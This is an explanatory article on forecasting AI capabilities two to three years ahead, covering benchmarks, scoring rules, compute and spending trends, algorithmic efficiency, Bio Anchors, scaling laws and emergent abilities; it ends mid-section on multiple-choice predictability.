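# Forecasting AI capabilities two to three years ahead: what can be predicted and what cannot

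## What is being forecast and how forecasts are scored

A forecast of AI capabilities is a statement, which others can check, of what AI systems will be able to do by a given date. These systems are mostly large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text and code and can then answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. Academics, AI companies, government bodies and hobbyists on forecasting websites publish forecasts for dates ranging from a few months ahead to the middle of the century. The time between the day a forecast is made and the date it concerns is its lead time.

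People often mix claims about capabilities, products and social effects when they talk about where AI will be in three years. A capability is what a system can do when someone sets it up well and tests it, whether or not anyone sells or uses it. For example, a forecast that a model will solve the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the world's strongest school-age mathematicians, by a certain date is a claim about capability. A forecast that a company will build a maths tutor on that model and that parents will pay for it is a claim about a product. A forecast that schools will then set less homework or hire fewer teachers is a claim about a social effect.

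Any one of these can come true without the others. A model may solve olympiad problems and still make a poor tutor, because an olympiad score doesn't measure how well it can guess why a thirteen-year-old is stuck on fractions. A company may sell millions of subscriptions to a tutor that runs on a much weaker model. Homework may become pointless even without a tutoring product, if pupils paste their exercises into a general chatbot.

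Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, make the same distinctions for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define roughly as the ability to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They separate when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from when widespread products use it and when it starts to measurably affect productivity, jobs or security. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be correct. RAND, a US research organisation, published the report; language models drafted most of the text and the researchers checked it.

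### From computing power to classrooms

Several steps lie between a company's spending on chips and a change in a school, and people make forecasts about every one.

The chain starts with inputs such as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives a model's prediction error from its size, data and training compute. Inputs are in principle the easiest part of the chain to count, but companies keep many of the figures private. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compiled a sample of 62 AI systems and found that only seven had both a public estimate of training compute and a measurement of how long a task they can complete. The sample is not exhaustive, but it includes the best-known systems. Even with full figures, compute would not fully determine a model's scores, because developers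 also find new training methods and choose which skills to train for.

Forecasters also predict scores on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a collection of olympiad problems with a marking scheme, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Forecasters mostly follow frontier models, the most capable models at a given date. A benchmark is saturated when the best of these models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, became saturated as accuracy rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% for several models by 2024. Human experts score about 90%. Because individual benchmarks saturate, the research institute Epoch AI combines many of them into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

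A score is also a less simple thing than it looks. Slightly simplified, Costa writes it as

score = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε

where θ is the model's underlying ability, p the way the testers prompt the model and the software they wrap around it, r the computing budget for answering, j the judge or marking procedure, and ε the noise. The function h changes with the benchmark and its version. So the olympiad model can gain points while θ stays put, for instance because the testers allow it fifty attempts at each problem instead of one. A forecast of "90% on benchmark X" that leaves p, r and j open is a forecast of several different numbers.

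Other forecasts concern the work a model can finish, usually measured by its time horizon. This is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate (50% or 80%). METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures time horizons largely on software tasks. Many of those are verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check automatically, such as code that must pass tests or an olympiad problem with a numerical answer. A task like "Get this class up to standard by June" can't be checked this way, and it also involves other people, missing information and instructions that change halfway.

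Forecasts about products also depend on decisions about price, design and liability. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that hardly anyone was using OpenAI's "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, nearly a year after their first release. Use then rose dramatically with GPT-5, which switches between models automatically. The capability was already on sale, and the change in the product led more people to use it. To measure commercial growth, forecasters usually track annualized revenue, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, not the revenue a company books in a year.

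Social effects come last and have the most causes. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, divides the process into invention (new methods, such as language models), innovation (products that people can use), adoption (a person or firm decides to use one) and diffusion (use spreads through society, sometimes only after firms reorganise or laws change). Narayanan's slide deck of the same name gives an example that goes from language models to an AI code editor, then to individuals who make simple apps with AI, then to extreme personalisation. On this view, each stage has its own speed limit. The standard precedent is electricity, where factory owners in the United States waited two to four decades between first adopting it and seeing productivity gains across the sector, largely because they had to redesign their factories around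 it.

Whether AI will repeat that history is disputed. Sarma and colleagues note that companies can distribute software almost instantly, that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, and that sufficiently capable systems might help with their own deployment. There is less dispute that social impacts are harder to forecast than technical capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor take this view, and say the impacts three to five years out are "anyone's guess" even if one considers only existing capabilities. They have a thesis to defend, but Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which analyses a survey of people who expected much faster progress than Narayanan and Kapoor do, also found better forecasts for benchmarks than for real-world impacts.

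Some later steps in the chain also affect earlier ones. Revenue from products pays for the next round of chips, and angry parents can push a legislature to restrict an AI tutor that works well.

### Why two to three years is a lead time of its own

Two to three years is an awkward middle range for forecasting AI capabilities. A forecast six months ahead depends largely on inside knowledge, because the models that companies will release are already in training or under test, and some employees can look at them. Twenty years ahead, nobody knows what the chips will be, let alone the training methods.

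AI companies will release many models over two to three years. Sarma and colleagues note that xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a major new model in the 25 days from 17 November to 11 December 2025. Anthropic released its next one on 5 February 2026, 73 days after its previous one. At that rate, a single company would release ten models in two years, most of them modest improvements. Nobody can yet test the model that a three-year forecast is about, because it hasn't been trained.

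A large data centre needs land, permits, a power supply and construction, which together often take years, so companies have already planned or started much of the capacity that will train the models of 2028 and 2029. Forecasters can count that capacity, so two to three years ahead they can observe a good part of the inputs but none of the models.

Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, so a three-year forecast of a score on today's hardest test may resolve when that test no longer distinguishes between the best models.

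### Three ways to make a forecast

The first method is to extend a trend. METR's 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The doubling time is how long a quantity that grows exponentially takes to double, and with a doubling time of D months a horizon H grows in t months to

H × 2^(t/D).

If the starting point is one hour, a doubling time of D = 7 months gives about 35 hours after 36 months, which is most of a working week. D = 4 gives 512 hours, or around three months of full-time work. The forecast depends almost entirely on D and on whether D stays constant.

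Another method is to ask people for probabilities, through surveys of researchers, betting markets, or sites such as Metaculus, which pool the forecasts of many users. Some organisers turn to superforecasters, who are selected for their accuracy in past forecasting tournaments. People can consider things that trend lines leave out, such as a lawsuit or a rumour about a failed training run. But a good record on elections and wars may not carry over to a technology without precedent.

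The third is to write a scenario, a dated story that forecasts the whole chain together. The best-known is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through events in detail is worthwhile even if a particular hypothesis is unlikely. Ten independent claims that each have an 80% chance of coming true have only an 11% chance of all coming true (0.8^10), so even good scenarios will rarely come true in full. They are still useful for checking whether the forecasts for compute, products and politics fit together.

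### Resolution, calibration and the Brier score

To score a forecast, someone has to decide what happened. This decision is called the resolution, and it goes wrong surprisingly often. One question in the survey that Epoch AI analysed was whether OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for persuasion from medium to high during 2025. OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk framework that April, so the question could no longer be resolved.

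Narrow criteria make forecasting questions easier to resolve but less meaningful. Narayanan and Kapoor criticize a Metaculus question on "human-machine intelligence parity" because its criteria are exam questions in maths, physics and computer science. Forecasters put the chance of parity by 2040 at 95%, which Narayanan and Kapoor think reveals very little about whether AI will replace professional workers. I think the criticism is fair, but with broader criteria, two honest judges could disagree about the outcome. They could readily agree on whether "a model reaches a gold-medal score under contest rules", but "AI transforms schools" is too vague to resolve clearly.

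With enough resolved questions, one can check a forecaster's calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 30% chance, about 30% of them happen. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. If 30% of the milestones in some class arrive on time, a forecaster who gives every one of them a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated.

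The Brier score takes in both qualities. For a stated probability f and an outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is (f − o)², averaged over questions. Lower is better. Here is the olympiad example with invented probabilities and outcomes:

| Claim | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a gold-medal score | 90% | happened | 0.01 |
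| A tutor built on it gains a million paying users | 60% | did not happen | 0.36 |
| One school in ten stops setting maths homework | 20% | did not happen | 0.04 |

The average is 0.41 / 3, or about 0.14. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) reports that in early 2026, after adjusting for question difficulty, superforecasters scored 0.086 and the best language models 0.103 on ForecastBench, a standing test of forecasting skill.

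Squaring the difference gives forecasters the best expected score when they report the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. If she says 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she says 100% to sound decisive, it is 0.3 × 1² = 0.30, which is worse. Without squaring, her expected score would be 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so she would do better to exaggerate.

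Three questions can't establish a forecaster's skill, and thirty questions about AI may not be much better. If progress runs faster than expected, most of the forecasts miss in the same direction, so the thirty answers provide about as much evidence as a handful of independent ones.

Most questions about AI milestones are of the form "will this happen by date X?", and scoring them before the deadline can also mislead. If forecasters correctly give each of a hundred events a 50% chance of happening by 2030, perhaps fifteen will have happened by the end of 2026, but no question can have resolved "no" because the deadline hasn't passed. Anyone who scores only those fifteen will conclude that forecasters badly underestimated progress, although every forecast was correct. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, found this effect in Metaculus data. Only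 35 of 2,018 resolved questions had deadlines still in the future, but including them made events look 1.47 percentage points more frequent for the same forecast probabilities. Lehmann recommends excluding every question whose deadline has not passed, even if it has already resolved.

### Scoring a number by months early or late

Forecasts of a quantity need a different kind of score, and the easiest to read is the error measured in time. *AI 2027* forecast that the leading AI company would reach a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI reached it in October, so the forecast was four months too early. That is a large error for a scenario published only in April, about two months before the forecast date. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) therefore expresses results as a pace, where 1 means that events keep up with the scenario and 0.5 means that they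 move half as fast. Dividing the forecast two months by the roughly six it took puts the valuation at well under half the forecast pace.

For a quantity that grows exponentially, one can turn a miss in size into a miss in time:

months late = D × log₂(forecast / actual).

If a forecaster expected a time horizon of 16 hours and the measured value is 8 hours, progress is one doubling behind the forecast. That is a delay of seven months if the time horizon doubles every seven months, or four months if it doubles every four.

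Scores with a ceiling behave differently, since a small gap near the top can take a long time to close. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, by the middle of 2025. Six months later, at the end of the year, the best score was 80.9%, still about four points short.

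## Computing power, money and efficiency

Inputs are the most predictable part of an AI forecast, because companies have to commit to chips, power and buildings years before they can use them to train a model.

In November 2025, for example, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced a $50 billion plan for computing infrastructure in the United States. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes the contracts behind it. Anthropic committed to lease more than a gigawatt's worth of Google's AI chips for five years (a gigawatt can power roughly a million US homes). Investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion for the chips in about 16 instalments as the racks arrive. Some $24 billion of this is due to be paid out by summer 2027. Lenders provided another $15.2 billion for five data centres before construction began, and the first lease at one of them runs for ten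 years. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone, which backed the chip deal, call it the first on a platform for more than 20 gigawatts through 2028.

A platform for 20 gigawatts is an ambition, and some of it may never be built, but the timing is easier to predict. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so a site where construction hasn't started by the end of 2026 will probably be used for little training before 2029.

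### How fast the inputs are growing

The same dashboard, which Epoch AI updated in November 2026, gives these growth rates. The last column extends each of them for three years.

| Input | Growth per year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models (since 2020) | 5× | 125× |
| Cost of training them | 3.5× | 43× |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter (since 2024) | 2.5× | 16× |
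| Chip performance per dollar (since 2023) | 1.49× | 3.3× |

The rows are consistent, since 3.5 times the money at 1.49 times the performance per dollar buys about 5.2 times the compute. Grok 4, the largest training run known to Epoch AI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. It cost around $500 million, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). If spending grew 3.5× a year for three years, the largest run would cost about $21 billion.

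The largest known data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok. It has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chips that analysts use as a unit. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028.

Such figures can be used to estimate a rough ceiling for a single training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The whole of Hyperion, running for nine months, would supply 60 to 280 times as much compute. If training compute grew fivefold a year from GPT-4.5's release, a run in late 2028 would need more than 300 times as much as GPT-4.5 did. One site of that size would therefore fall short of the trend, and a company would have to link several sites to stay on it.

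OpenAI has published its power capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. If that means 12, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes, capacity would grow 2.5× a year, slower than the 3× a year of the previous two years.

### Spending plans, and how well analysts forecast them

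In February 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $650 billion that year on data centres and other capital projects (Day and Bang, 2026, *AI race sends Big Tech's capital spending to stratospheric high*). By November, the total had risen to more than $720 billion (International Business Times, 2026, *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*). A forecast based only on the companies' February plans would have been about 10% too low.

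Stock analysts, who have to forecast before the companies announce anything, did far worse. Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates* (2026) reports that by August they had raised their initial estimates for fiscal 2027 by an average of 183% across the same four companies and Oracle, compared with a usual revision of 33% over the past decade. They raised their Alphabet estimate from $82 billion to $301 billion. Capital spending is therefore easy to forecast one year ahead and much harder beyond that.

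Their errors have so far been underestimates, but investors now worry that spending will be cut. The five companies spent $230.4 billion in their most recent quarter, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). That was more than double the figure a year earlier and $31.8 billion more than their operations generated. In Bank of America's November survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the large data-centre owners to announce a spending cut within six months. The bank estimates that the companies will spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, which would be about $163 billion more than they take in, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

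### What could slow growth by 2028 or 2029

Developers have lengthened training runs by about 1.4× a year since 2020, and longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and expects frontier models to reach that limit around 2027 (90% interval: 2025 to 2029). After that, developers who want training compute to keep growing at the same rate will need to use more chips at once.

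The largest AI developers can get some of the chips they need by taking a larger share of the world's supply. Epoch AI estimates that the five with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute was growing about 4× a year and the world's about 3×. If the five together started at 45% and their compute grew at OpenAI's rate while the world's kept growing 3× a year, they would be using all of the world's AI compute by late 2028.

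From then on, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's. For compute to keep growing 4× a year, capital spending would have to more than double annually, even with better chips. Spending of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 would have to exceed $2 trillion in 2028 and $4 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI has begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically by then. Yet on its own dashboard, it describes the present trends as likely to continue through 2030.

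AI companies' spending on compute is still growing fast. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings, puts Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and growing 4× a year, with OpenAI's growing 3× a year. Even if spending stopped growing, computing power would keep increasing, because companies would add chips to their stock for years and each generation of chips would be better than the last.

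### Who gets the chips

Even a forecaster who knew exactly how many chips OpenAI will have in 2028 wouldn't know how much compute will go into its best model, because OpenAI can divide the chips between four uses. Pre-training teaches a model to predict enormous amounts of text. Post-training then shapes it for particular tasks, increasingly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training process strengthens whatever earned a good score. The other two uses are research experiments and running models for customers. In 2024 experiments took up most of OpenAI's compute, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

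GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, shows how this can upset a forecast. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times the training compute of the one before. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations for pre-training alone, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* It probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI attributes this to a change in where compute was most useful. Until September 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times more on pre-training than on post-training. New techniques for training reasoning models then made post-training so effective that developers could cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. As an illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could now match an earlier one that had used $200 million and $2 million.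 OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model the size of GPT-4.5, but this would have taken more experiments and data, and Anthropic was already ahead in coding. Meanwhile, OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. A forecaster could therefore have predicted OpenAI's computing budget correctly and still derived a badly wrong estimate of GPT-5's training compute from it.

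GPT-5 was not the only exception. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Fivefold annual growth would have multiplied compute by 56 over that period. The fivefold trend describes the largest training runs, which did not reliably produce the best models.

Epoch AI expected the focus on scaling post-training instead of pre-training to be brief. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would reach the same level in only eight months. Further scaling would then cost as much as it used to, so Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would need more compute than GPT-4.5. Outsiders will struggle to check such predictions because there is little data on closed models after early 2025. They also don't know how companies divide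 their current chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* gives estimates of 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025.

### Effective compute

Better algorithms and better training data let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. To put such gains on the same scale as hardware, researchers use effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain.

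If a new method halves the operations that a given capability requires, 10²⁶ operations do the work that used to take 2 × 10²⁶.

Researchers have to infer the efficiency gain from the scores, release dates and training compute of past models, and their estimates differ widely. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, starts from an earlier estimate of about 3× a year for pre-training between 2012 and 2023. For models from 2023 to 2025, with post-training included, it estimates 16× to 60× a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece, gives a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×.

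Over three years these differences compound. Suppose training compute itself grows 125-fold, as in the trend above:

| Efficiency gain per year | Efficiency gain after three years | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 27× | about 3,400× |
| 10× | 1,000× | 125,000× |
| 60× | 216,000× | 27 million × |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 8,000. By comparison, the 90% interval for growth in training compute is 4× to 6× a year, which compounds to between 64× and 216× over three years. Those two totals differ by a factor of only 3.4.

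The 60× figure probably shouldn't be used to forecast the best models, because it measures catch-up. For each capability level, MIRI fitted a line through the models that had reached it with the least compute so far. The median line gives 16×, and 60× comes from an average with subjective weights. Developers who are catching up can train on the outputs of a stronger model that someone else paid for, an advantage the leader lacks. Some models may also have been trained to do well on the benchmarks, which would make them look more capable than they are.

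Even a gain of 10× a year is hard to reconcile with how little the algorithms have changed. It implies a millionfold gain in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, whose designs are fairly similar. Epoch AI suggests that much of the gain may come from better data, and that some methods may improve efficiency more when developers use more compute. In one experiment, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Real training runs are many orders of magnitude larger, so this is weak evidence about them. But if the pattern holds, a slowdown in chips after 2028 would also slow the gains in efficiency, so a forecaster couldn't treat the two as independent.

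The huge range matters less for some forecasts than the table suggests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, write a model's capability score as

C = k ln F + b,

where F is training compute, k is how strongly the score responds to it, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed score falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, each of which Meta had trained with one recipe at several sizes. Their central result is exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year, with a range from 1× to 50×. Llama 2 alone gives 4× and Llama 3.1 gives 20×.

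The Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 estimates imply almost the same progress in capability. When training compute grows fivefold a year, capability C rises by k ln 5 + Δb, which is 0.58 points a year with the Llama 2 values (k = 0.20, Δb = 0.26) and 0.59 with the Llama 3.1 values (k = 0.12, Δb = 0.40). The totals are close because both estimates have to fit the same history, so if compute explains less of the past progress, efficiency must explain more. If compute stopped growing, the estimates would differ much more, with a yearly gain of 0.26 points on the first and 0.40 on the second. Forecasters can therefore extend the capability trend without knowing how much progress comes from efficiency, as long as compute keeps growing at its usual pace, but they need to know this to forecast when effective compute will reach a fixed threshold.

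### Biological Anchors

The best-known forecast of that second kind is the Biological Anchors report, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra published in 2020. Her method had four steps:

1. Estimate how many operations it would take to train an AGI with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew, so Cotra took several guesses from biology, for instance that an AGI needs about as much computing capacity as a human brain, and combined them in a weighted average.
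2. Project how much compute developers will be able to afford each year, from growth in their spending and the falling price of an operation.
3. Project how far better algorithms will reduce the number of operations needed.
4. Find the date at which the affordable amount meets the required amount.

The Bio Anchors forecast centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls that date no longer plausible, judging by current expert opinion, which could itself be wrong. Nobody can check the date yet, but there are now several years of data to compare the forecast's growth rates with.

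John Crox made that comparison in a 2025 report card on Tom Davidson's model, which had extended Cotra's in 2023 by letting AI speed up AI research. According to Astral Codex Ten, both Cotra and Davidson came close on companies' willingness to spend and on the price of compute, so they more or less foresaw the data-centre boom. They didn't account for training runs getting longer. Their large error was in efficiency, which Cotra expected to grow by 30% a year. The Epoch AI data Crox used show it tripling each year. Together with 3.6-fold annual growth in physical compute (less than Epoch AI's current fivefold figure), this makes effective compute grow about 10.7× a year.

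Cotra had warned readers that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Her main source was a study of image-recognition programs by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained six models from 2012 to 2019 and found that the last needed 44 times fewer operations than the first to reach the same accuracy, a gain of about 70% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for AGI, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test but couldn't do that for a system that didn't exist. Later research suggested that progress was faster for frontier models, because they still had plenty of room to improve, whereas researchers had already found most of the savings in the easy task of matching a 2012 image classifier. Her adjustment made the error worse, but even the unadjusted 70% would have been far too low.

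If physical compute grows 3.6× a year, effective compute grows about 4.7× a year when efficiency improves by 30% a year, and 10.7× when it improves about threefold. A forecaster who assumes the slower rate when the faster one is correct will expect a level of effective compute in three years that arrives in just under two. A level expected in fifteen years will arrive in about ten, so the error grows from about one year to about five as the lead time lengthens.

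Crox also put the newer figures into Davidson's model, which moved the model's predicted date for full automation of the economy from about 2040 to about 2030. The growth rates account for roughly half of that shift. The rest comes from Crox's estimate that 2024 AI systems could already automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. That estimate is much harder to check than a count of chips.

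## From computing power to test scores

A forecaster with a good estimate of a developer's future computing power still has to convert it into test scores. Before developers train a model, they can calculate quite accurately how well it will predict text, but they have much more trouble forecasting which problems it will solve.

### The scaling law

During pre-training, a language model reads text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and gives every possible next token a probability. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how researchers turn these probabilities into a measure of error. If a model that has read "I really like" gives "chocolate" a probability of 50%, its error on that token is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If it gives "chocolate" only 10%, the error is 2.30. The model's average error over a large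 body of text is its loss, also known as cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls smoothly as developers increase model size, data and compute, with some of the trends holding over seven orders of magnitude. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula that most researchers now start from:

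L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can be sure which word follows "My sister's name is". A/N^a is the extra loss from using a finite model, and B/D^b is the extra loss from using finite data. The exponents a and b set how quickly those two terms shrink as N and D grow.

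Hoffmann and colleagues reported E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Two years later, Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data from one of the paper's figures and found that these constants fitted it poorly. Their own fit gave E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37.

Here is the corrected formula applied to Chinchilla, the model Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their findings, and to a model with 125 times the compute, which is three years of growth at the current rate. Compute is roughly 6 × parameters (N) × tokens (D), so the larger model has about 11 times as many of each.

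| | Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) | 125 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| A/N^a | 0.082 | 0.035 |
| B/D^b | 0.075 | 0.031 |
| Loss | 1.974 | 1.883 |

The typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token, e^(−L), rises from 13.9% to 15.2%. This seems a small gain for 125 times the compute, and a forecaster can't tell from it alone what the larger model could do. The original constants would have given a predicted fall in loss of 0.127 instead of 0.090, about 40% more. So even a well-fitted curve can give wrong predictions when a forecaster extends it far enough.

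Compute alone doesn't determine loss either, because loss also depends on how developers divide that compute between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to use most of any extra compute for larger models. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, and the corrected formula gives Gopher a loss of 2.000. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and did better with slightly more compute.

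The constants also apply to only one recipe, meaning one model design and one data mixture, and developers will change their recipes many times in three years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心. That is less than a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, so a scaling law with fixed constants would probably have ranked all of these models below Grok 4.

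### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI gave the best-known demonstration of a scaling law in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a curve to the losses of smaller models, all trained in the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any partial results. The loss was measured on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data, and it matched the prediction almost exactly.

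OpenAI also tried to predict GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, using models with up to a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six levels of difficulty by how well the smaller models did on them. It then extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate, which changes more regularly than the pass rate itself. The forecast for the third-easiest level was accurate, and most of the others were nearly as good, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest level.

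OpenAI could not predict GPT-4's score on a test called Hindsight Neglect. In a typical question, someone takes a bet with a 90% chance of losing a lot of money and happens to win, and the model has to say whether taking the bet was the right decision. Before GPT-4, larger models did worse than smaller ones because they judged the decision by its lucky outcome. GPT-4 got nearly every question right, though anyone extending the trend would have predicted that it would do worse than earlier models.

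The successes were impressive, but OpenAI had advantages that a forecaster looking three years ahead lacks. It knew how much compute GPT-4 would get, had already settled the training recipe, and could train as many small models with that recipe as it liked.

### From a smooth curve to a sudden jump

A benchmark usually counts an answer as right or wrong, and this can turn a steady fall in loss into a sudden rise in the score. Suppose a problem has a 20-token answer and the model must get every token right. If its average loss on those tokens is ℓ, the chance of a fully correct answer is e^(−20ℓ). In this table the loss halves from each row to the next:

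| Loss per answer token | Typical probability of the right token | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 67% | 0.03% |
| 0.20 | 82% | 1.8% |
| 0.10 | 90% | 14% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 37% |
| 0.025 | 98% | 61% |

On a test of 100 such problems, the first model would probably solve none and the next about two. The loss has already halved, and two more halvings will take the score to 37%, but an observer could easily conclude from the first two scores that language models can't do the task. The rise is even sharper if testers record only the model's most likely answer, because the score on a problem then stays at zero until the right answer becomes more likely than any wrong one.

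*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected many such jumps. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that it could not be predicted by extending the smaller models' results. In arithmetic with numbers of a few digits, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training used about 2 × 10²² operations, and then scores rose quickly.

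Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rules produced most of these jumps. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic answers, performance improved gradually with model size. When they added test problems, they found that even the small models scored slightly above zero. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under just two strict scoring rules. They also created "emergent" abilities in image-recognition networks by scoring them more strictly.

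Smoother scoring rules only partly solve the problem of predicting sudden jumps. The all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. For example, a payment to an account number with one wrong digit goes to the wrong person. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found tasks on which models stayed at chance until their pre-training loss fell below a certain level and then began to improve, even under smoother scoring rules. Forecasters also need the models' token probabilities to see gradual progress beneath a flat score. Companies that sell closed models rarely publish these, so outsiders can still be surprised by a jump that the developer could have predicted.

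### Why multiple-choice tests are harder to predict

One might expect multiple-choice tests to be easier, since the model only has to pick a letter. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) explain why they aren't in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* The score depends on the probability of the right option and also on the probabilities of the particular wrong options next to it. Here is an example with invented numbers:

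| Model | Right option | Strongest wrong option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5% | 4% | right |
| Medium | 10% | 15% | wrong |
| Large | 20% | 18% | right |

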